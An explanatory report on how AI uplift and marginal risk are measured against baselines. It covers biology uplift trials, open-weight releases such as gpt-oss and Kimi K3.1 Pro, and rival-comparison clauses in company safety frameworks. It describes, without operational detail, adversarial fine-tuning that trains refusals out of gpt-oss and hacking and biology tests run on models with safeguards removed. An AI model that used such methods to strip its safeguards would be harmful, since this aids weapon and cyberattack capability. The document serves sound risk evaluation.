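The organisers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI system, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. Everyone attempts the same task, either a written plan or a harmless stand-in for part of the real work, and experts score the results. The average score of the control group, which works without the AI system, is the baseline. Random assignment removes most of the guesswork about how the other volunteers would have done without the system, but the organisers must still decide what "without AI" should mean. The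 control group could have textbooks, a search engine or last year's chatbot, and the same AI system would look less useful against each of these than against the one before.

### Plans on paper

Two trials published in January 2024 used internet access alone as the baseline, and neither found that AI helped much. RAND, a US policy research organisation, had about a dozen three-person teams spend seven weeks planning a biological attack, with each person working up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans.

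OpenAI gave written questions to 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. Experts with GPT-4, then the company's best model, scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with the internet alone. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. Each group had only about 25 people, so differences this size could easily have come from chance.

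Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran similar trials with stronger models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025. Its system card (the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model) gives average scores of 63% with the model and 25% without it. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons, and added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

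Anthropic justifies this control group by arguing that testers should compare a model with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. That was a natural choice in 2023 but debatable by 2025, because by then the easiest alternative to one company's chatbot was, for many people, another company's chatbot.

### Work in a laboratory

Carrying out a plan also takes laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory techniques and saw no uplift from Claude. But the people without Claude did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for it to help.

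*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run mostly by researchers at an organisation called Active Site. The researchers assigned 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques to an AI group of 77 and a control group of 76. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus, using materials that cannot cause disease. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

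The control group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous answers switched off.

The team's main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped. But the trial was unlikely to detect a benefit. By the researchers' own calculation, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 27% and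 12%. With so few people finishing, two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Other measures favoured AI. People who had it did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it may have given none. The result applies to models that their makers have since replaced several times.

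### Trials in recent system cards

More recent models have had smaller trials. To test Claude Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures.

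In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic describes no control group. The graders found the plans no better overall than those from the previous generation of Claude, and did not compare them with plans by people working unaided.

In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to seven chemists with doctorates and only the internet to three more. It reports significant uplift over the control group, but with only three people in that group, one unusually good or bad chemist could shift the average a lot. Five teams of three also planned a biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no control group for that trial.

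### One trial, several verdicts

In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, the model's measured benefit depended on what the comparison group used. Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. They averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6 users, who averaged 6.6, but only 1.3 fewer than people using the older Claude Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. Here the older baseline made the new model look less powerful, which is unusual. Anthropic points out that conditions differed between the trials, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work and the others had three.

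The company judged the result by an absolute standard, which the control group's results can't affect, rather than by any of these comparisons. It had decided to consider the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged 4.3. This standard makes sense if the concern is whether anyone can produce a working protocol, since a plan with four fatal errors fails even if an unaided person's plan would have had twice as many. But it could miss a large uplift that stops just short of success, and the next model might close the gap.

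The most important decision in the Active Site trial was to block AI summaries, which would have given the control group help from a language model in almost every search. Blocking them made the baseline clearly defined, but it no longer resembles the internet that most people use. The control group could also watch videos, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. If the organisers had given the control group only textbooks, AI would probably have received credit for much of what participants could have learned from videos.

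Which control group is better depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A group with no access to AI is more useful for finding out whether society needs better screening of laboratory orders. A group that uses last year's models is more relevant to whether a particular model should be released, although it has all the problems of a moving baseline.

### Differences and ratios

Even when researchers agree on the control group, they can compare it with the AI group in two common ways. They can subtract the control group's success rate from the AI group's, or divide the AI group's rate by the control group's.

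| Result | With AI | Control group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for written plans, Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 25% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Success in cell culture, Hong and colleagues | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Three central laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Invented example of a very hard task | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 points | 10 |

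The cell-culture result, from 153 people, can be reported in three ways. The difference of 13.5 percentage points means about one extra success for every seven people who get AI. The ratio of 1.25 means that success was a quarter more common with AI. The failure rate was 44.7% in the control group and 31.2% in the AI group, so one could also report that AI prevented three in ten failures. The third version makes AI sound like a powerful tool, while the second makes it sound like a minor convenience.

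To decide which figure matters, it helps to write down what the harm depends on. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm that AI adds along each route to an attack as follows:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a successful attempt. If AI changes only P, the added harm is N × h times the change in P, which seems to favour comparing the two values of P by subtraction.

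The percentage-point difference found in a trial doesn't carry over to harder tasks. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a task, each with a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If AI added 13.5 percentage points to each person's chance, as it did in cell culture, there would be 13 or 14 extra successes a year. If it instead multiplied each person's chance by 1.25, there would be one extra success in 400 years. The first assumption is clearly unrealistic for a task this hard, so the ratio is the safer figure to carry over, but it isn't very safe either. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. On a task that 1% of people manage unaided, it could reach 100. A small ratio on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the ratio would be small on a hard one.

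No uplift trial measures how many people would try to make a biological weapon (N), because the organisers decide how many take part. If chatbots encourage more people to try, the harm could rise even if each person's chance of success stayed the same. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biology is too limited to support a numerical threshold.

### Novices and experts

The baseline also depends on who is in the control group. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' scores rose more than the students', although neither rise was significant. Several experts who tried Mythos Preview thought it was most useful in areas where the user knew least, but one of them warned that this might be an illusion, since people outside their own field are worse at spotting errors. With Mythos 5, however, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model on scientific tasks.

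Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may gain less from AI than test scores imply. Developers usually test models with questions written by experts in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often gave the wrong sequences and supplies for one of the central tasks. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

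"Novice" also covers a wide range of people. Half of the Active Site participants came from biological fields, though most had very little laboratory experience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups on computer-based tasks: ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific backgrounds who could program in Python. A philosophy graduate and a second-year biology student may both count as novices, but they would perform very differently without AI, and uplift is measured against that performance.

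The right participants for a trial depend on which danger it is about. Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons, where it worries about people with basic technical training, and another for new weapons, where the concern is well-funded teams of experts. Its virology trial concerned known weapons but used PhD-level biologists. That choice is cautious in one respect, because if biologists with the model still make errors that would make the attempt fail, people with less training probably will too. But the trial may underestimate the uplift for novices, who start from a lower baseline and may have more to gain.

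In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to work on a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalist biologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams, and Anthropic concludes that the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise doesn't show how large that advantage would have been without it. With only three teams on each side, that advantage may have been small, or the generalists may simply have been good.

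### Years written into the thresholds

Developers use these results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold defined by how much a model helps people also needs a baseline, and two companies specify a year for that baseline in their thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a level called High for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", according to the definition quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary. The 2021 baseline may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version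 of the framework was on the way, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets a threshold for new weapons that applies if a well-funded team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". The threshold for known weapons gives no baseline year. Until Anthropic revised the wording in May, the threshold for new weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" such teams. The company had acknowledged that, taken literally, this already described many models that merely made people more productive.

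The two years between the baselines matter because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Any help that a novice could get from GPT-4 counts as uplift on OpenAI's baseline. Anthropic's baseline already includes that help, so a new model exactly as helpful as GPT-4 would add nothing to it.

The main argument for a fixed year is that the standard can't drift as models improve. On a test of virology troubleshooting, human experts averaged 22.1%, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Mythos 5 shows no gain over its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but it scores about two and a half times as high as the experts, whose average doesn't change with each release. Comparing each model only with the one before could lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *Evaluating AI Providers'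 Frontier Safety Frameworks* about several companies that compare themselves with rivals, since their standards could weaken together.

Neither company has waited for a trial to prove that a model crossed the company's threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company treated the product as High without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic likewise finds it hard to tell whether its Mythos models have passed the threshold for known weapons, and applies the safeguards anyway. The baseline's exact year matters less when a company acts because it can't rule out the risk. It will matter more if the company later wants to argue that a model is safe enough without those safeguards.

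### Volunteers from an earlier year

A baseline set in a past year is hard to reproduce in a trial. Anthropic states in its card for Mythos Preview that it measures uplift relative to the tools of 2023, but its control group had the internet of 2026 and no AI model. The group lacked the chatbots that people had in 2023, which makes the new model look more helpful than it would on the stated baseline. But the group could also read three more years of papers, videos and guides, which makes the model look less helpful.

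One advantage of a present-day control group is that both groups benefit equally from cheaper equipment and newer publications, so those changes aren't counted as effects of AI. The trial therefore measures what AI adds today more cleanly than a comparison between 2026 and 2021 would, but this isn't quite the comparison that OpenAI's threshold requires.

Volunteers' earlier use of AI is harder to control than their use during a session, because a firewall can't remove what they have already learned from a chatbot. In the Active Site trial, everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, and four of the 76 people in the control group later reported some use of AI tools to help them study. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions. In a few years, though, organisers may struggle to find undergraduates who haven't relied on AI since school.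 Their general knowledge of biology will come partly from AI, and so will many of the web pages they find. This would raise the control group's scores and make AI look less useful than it is. Some volunteers may also have lost the habit of searching for information without AI, which would lower the control group's scores and make AI look more useful than it is. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

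Anthropic has already used one substitute in the crop-disease exercise, where it asked expert graders how long the work would have taken without AI. They estimated between 40 and 95 working days, with an average of 72.5. The teams took 16 hours. By their average estimate, and assuming an eight-hour working day, the model made the teams about 36 times as fast, by far the largest uplift in any of these studies. It is also the only uplift measured against a baseline that is purely an estimate. Even informed estimates can be far off, as when Hong and colleagues' forecasters overestimated the control group's success rate by nearly a factor of two.

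Researchers can also test a model without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests from November 2026 in which OpenAI's model works on its own, including one in a simulated laboratory. Such tests become more relevant as models do more of the work themselves, but they measure ability rather than uplift, so their results still have to be compared with a human result.

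The most promising way to get a baseline from people working without AI is to use existing results. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has given the same sequence-design problem to 57 skilled people since 2018, and Anthropic compares its models' results with theirs. The early participants didn't have to be blocked from using AI models, because few could have helped them at the time. This approach works only for tasks on which people's results were recorded before such models became available.

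## Releasing a model's weights when similar ones are already public

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Once a company publishes the weights, other people have their own copies, so it can't block an abusive user, tighten the filters or withdraw the model as it could with a closed one. If it used the wrong baseline to judge the release safe, it can't correct the mistake afterwards.

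Open weights also make comparison easier. A company can download a rival's open model and test directly how it behaves without safeguards, but it can only estimate this for a closed model. Outsiders who hope to influence a release have to test the model before its weights come out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before the weights were public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also dates from that period.

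### Six steps for finding the marginal risk

By early 2024, researchers had published many warnings that open models would help scammers, hackers and terrorists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that few of these warnings showed how much open models added to existing dangers. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing this added risk, called marginal risk, and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

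| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
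| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Documented harm, as users can tune open models to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could cope | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a laptop or phone |
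| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

In the fourth step, an analyst can use more than one baseline, comparing open release with both the status quo and a restricted release, in which the company runs the model on its own servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, because users also get around the safeguards on closed models.

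Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, and four left out their uncertainties and assumptions. The study of biological weapons didn't describe the risk that existed without open models. The researchers concluded that these studies didn't show on their own that open models had made society less safe, but not that the studies were wrong.

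Verdicts reached this way go out of date quickly. The "low" rating in the table was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists on its *Open-weight models* page a test from October 2026 in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

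The framework also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet and the benefits of openness, such as independent research and competition. Kapoor and colleagues therefore say it can't settle a release decision by itself.

The US government took up the idea within months. A presidential order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency assessed the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general. On that basis, the agency concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights.

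According to a summary by the Benton Institute, NTIA did advise the government to track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, develop benchmarks that might trigger action, and keep restrictions available as an option.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used a similar comparison in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the published version of a model, and that attackers can train the refusals away.

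Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with the help of web browsing, at biology. They assumed the attacker was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

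OpenAI compared fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, and in biology also with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 only once, by one point. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds human baselines. All the models beat a strong expert's 63% on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, but none reached the 36.4% that a strong expert scored at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. In professional-level hacking contests, the version trained for hacking came within 3 points of o3. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on a whole network without help.

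OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the capability threshold in its safety framework, and concluded that a model no better than o3 was probably below it too. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible.

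The team did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated them and exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes this conclusion more cautious. But the study also considered only test scores, which makes the conclusion less cautious, because a model that is cheaper or easier to run can do more harm at the same score. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end graphics chip, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

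### The same scores with other baselines

According to the model card, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. These newer models were good enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out. OpenAI was right to include them, because anyone could download them by the time it made its release decision. But if it had finished testing a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance.

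| Baseline for biology | What the fine-tuned gpt-oss adds |
|---|---|
| All three open models | Little on most tests |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 alone | About 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests |
| o3, if attackers can get round its safeguards | Almost nothing |
| No open model of this class | Ability close to o3's, in a form that nobody can withdraw |

In the bottom row's scenario, every score is the same, so OpenAI could still have released gpt-oss on the argument from the High threshold. But it could not have said that the release would leave the capabilities of open models roughly unchanged, because gpt-oss would have been far ahead of any other open model. Without the release, attackers who wanted similar help would have had to get it from a closed model, where the company could notice them and cut them off.

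OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only on biology. On hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3. Later tests by CAISI suggest that a comparison with open models would have shown an increase in hacking ability. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, they scored 42.2% and 36.0%. CAISI's download figures also imply that people downloaded gpt-oss at least twice as often as DeepSeek R1 in the month after release, so gpt-oss might have reached more attackers even if the two models had scored the same.

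OpenAI's threshold argument is stronger than its comparison with other models because it doesn't depend on what other companies have released. But it works only while models stay below the High threshold, and Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach it if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer who wanted to publish the weights of a model above the threshold would have only the comparison to rely on.

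### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a case where the ability being compared was already high. The company launched it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During training, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at attacking software, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot left both out when training the version it released, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

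Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which a model must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The released model solved 81% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of three other models on the same test.

| Baseline | Baseline score | K3.1 Pro's difference |
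|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% | +47.7 points |

The top row measures what Moonshot achieved by removing the material, a comparison few developers have published. It doesn't measure the effect of publishing the weights. DeepSeek's model is the better baseline for that, and comparing the two models suggests that K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. But in the three months since K3, the share of these tasks that Moonshot's own open models solved had risen from a third to four fifths.

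The 81% may also understate what people can do with the weights. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so K3's weights could support a score far above K3's 33.3%. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing power, but some could train part of the missing ability back in. OpenAI had also found that after it roughly halved the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data, the model's biology scores were still about as good as one would expect from its general ability.

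Moonshot doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that came out at least three months earlier. It also argues that open weights help defenders, for example when they check old code that nobody has reviewed for security. Maier objected that nobody outside the company could check the comparison, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) soon provided outside evidence. It found that K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. This supports Moonshot's claim to be some months behind, but it also means that anyone can now download hacking ability that only the leading closed models had in June.

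### From "available now" to "available soon"

Researchers measure this delay by taking the best open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Barry did this for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in October 2026, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

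If the lag is fairly stable, any ability that a closed model has today will probably be free to download within a year. A developer can then argue that publishing the weights of a leading model doesn't create a danger but only brings it forward. In the simplest version of this argument,

added harm = m × L

where m is the extra harm per month while the ability is openly available, and L is the number of months until someone else would have released it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open access to some hacking ability causes two serious incidents a month. If nobody else would have released it for five years, publishing the weights now adds 120 incidents. If the lag is six months, it adds 12. If a rival is due to publish an equivalent next month, it adds two.

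The argument for counting future releases is that the baseline should predict what would otherwise have happened, and a fixed baseline predicts this badly because open models improve every few months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies the same reasoning to closed models. He argues that open models have improved so much that nobody can now confine powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions. If so, a company that restricts its best model gains a few months at most, and defenders have to do without the model in the meantime.

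The formula assumes that m is the same whenever the release happens. But if defenders first have six months to repair software, attackers who then get the model will find fewer flaws to exploit, so an early release does more harm than m × L suggests. AISI describes the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush to patch the internet after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that October, when even a few extra weeks would have helped.

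Forecasts of release can also be circular. Two developers with equally capable unpublished models might each expect the other to publish within six months, conclude that their own release would add little, and publish at once. Both predictions would come true, though perhaps neither developer would have published if it had expected the other to wait. The lag reflects developers' choices, and it can't show what they would do under a different rule.

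Nobody can download a model that doesn't exist yet, so using a forecast as the baseline also loses the main advantage of comparing open models. The rival's release may be late, weaker than expected or, like K3.1 Pro, deliberately trimmed. A developer who waits for a rival that does publish loses some time but can still release its own model, whereas one who publishes because of a rival that never appears can't take the weights back.

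It seems reasonable to count fully in the baseline only the models that people can already download. Future releases should count for less, though one that a rival has announced a date for should count for more than one predicted from a general trend. Even a confident forecast justifies subtracting only the harm that would occur after the expected release date.

### Substitutes and excuses

People who favour release say that ignoring substitutes means blaming a model for harm it doesn't cause. They argue that if an attacker would have used DeepSeek's model instead, keeping K3.1 Pro closed prevents no harm and denies everyone its benefits. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers have good reason to prefer open models, since they can remove the safety training and nobody monitors their use. He thinks American companies should publish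 weights more readily, and that defenders may gain more than attackers from better models because they outnumber them and have more computing power.

Critics reply that each release becomes the excuse for the next. In 2025 OpenAI pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2, among others, to show that gpt-oss added little. In 2026 Moonshot pointed to its competitors' closed models to justify K3.1 Pro. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, similar to the Frontier Model Forum's "risk creep". AISI's results fit that description. The hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen a great deal, but a developer who looks only at the gap between open and closed models would miss this, because the gap has stayed broadly the same.

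The two sides are partly answering different questions. The defenders are usually right that a single release may well change very little when close substitutes exist. But if every developer publishes whatever is no worse than its rivals' models, the comparison puts no limit on how dangerous open models can become, so the critics are right about the general practice. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method and advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases reached dangerous levels without any single one standing out. For hacking, developers would have to decide how much ability is too much to publish, even if a rival has already published a model with that ability.

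## Company policies that compare risk with rivals' models

OpenAI and Moonshot justified publishing weights partly by pointing to what other companies had already released. Several companies that keep their models closed make the same comparison in their safety frameworks, which allow them to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protection. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025. At least six of those frameworks referred to rivals' models as a baseline, explicitly or by implication.

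The case for such clauses is that safeguards cost money and slow a company down, and they achieve little if the people they block can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a standard fixed in the past could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with fewer safeguards. But Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

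### What the six policies allow

The wording varies considerably between companies. Anthropic's rules come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and Williams and colleagues quote the other five policies as they stood in October 2025.

| Company and version | Baseline | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model that is as dangerous but lacks comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
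| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | How well the company protects a model from theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model counts as having a dangerous capability |
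| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The risks that other developers' systems pose | Whether to go ahead when the whole industry's risk is high |

OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions. It may lower its requirements in one area, such as biology, if another developer releases a system that has reached the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

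The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rivals would still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective, but the share of requests that got through would rise from 1% to 39%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent that, and the framework doesn't say how large an increase in risk would be meaningful.

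Google DeepMind has partly retreated from such comparisons. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones, but it removed that line in September. It kept a statement that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry applies them, and a clause on security levels, though the wording of that clause seems to have become looser. In June the Frontier Model Forum quoted a version that compared a model with widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". A rival's model that had already contributed to a disaster therefore could not have served as the baseline. The only test in the September version is whether the other models have weaker security.

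Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier than OpenAI, when they decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after accepting that a model is dangerous enough to need them, whereas a comparison at the threshold can prevent a model from being classed as dangerous at all. Under Meta's test, which is the strictest, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

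This test gives strange results when two models are equally capable. Suppose two companies release models on the same day, and either model would let a small group build a chemical weapon that it could not have built the day before. In this case of overdetermination, neither model is uniquely enabling, because the group could use the other if one were withdrawn. If the releases had been a week apart, the first model would have met the test and the second would not. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

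### Anthropic's rules for relying on marginal risk

Anthropic's policy has changed more than the others. The first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Its reason was that it would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer.

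That policy used the world of 2023 as the baseline for deciding whether a model needed stronger safeguards, and rivals' current models as the baseline for deciding whether Anthropic could lower them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise, made in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to hold back dangerous models until it could keep their risks acceptable. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It describes the old policy as aiming for acceptable absolute risk whatever other developers did, which overlooks the clause about lowering safeguards in response to them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

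Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must now disclose more when a decision depends on marginal risk. This rule applies if Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

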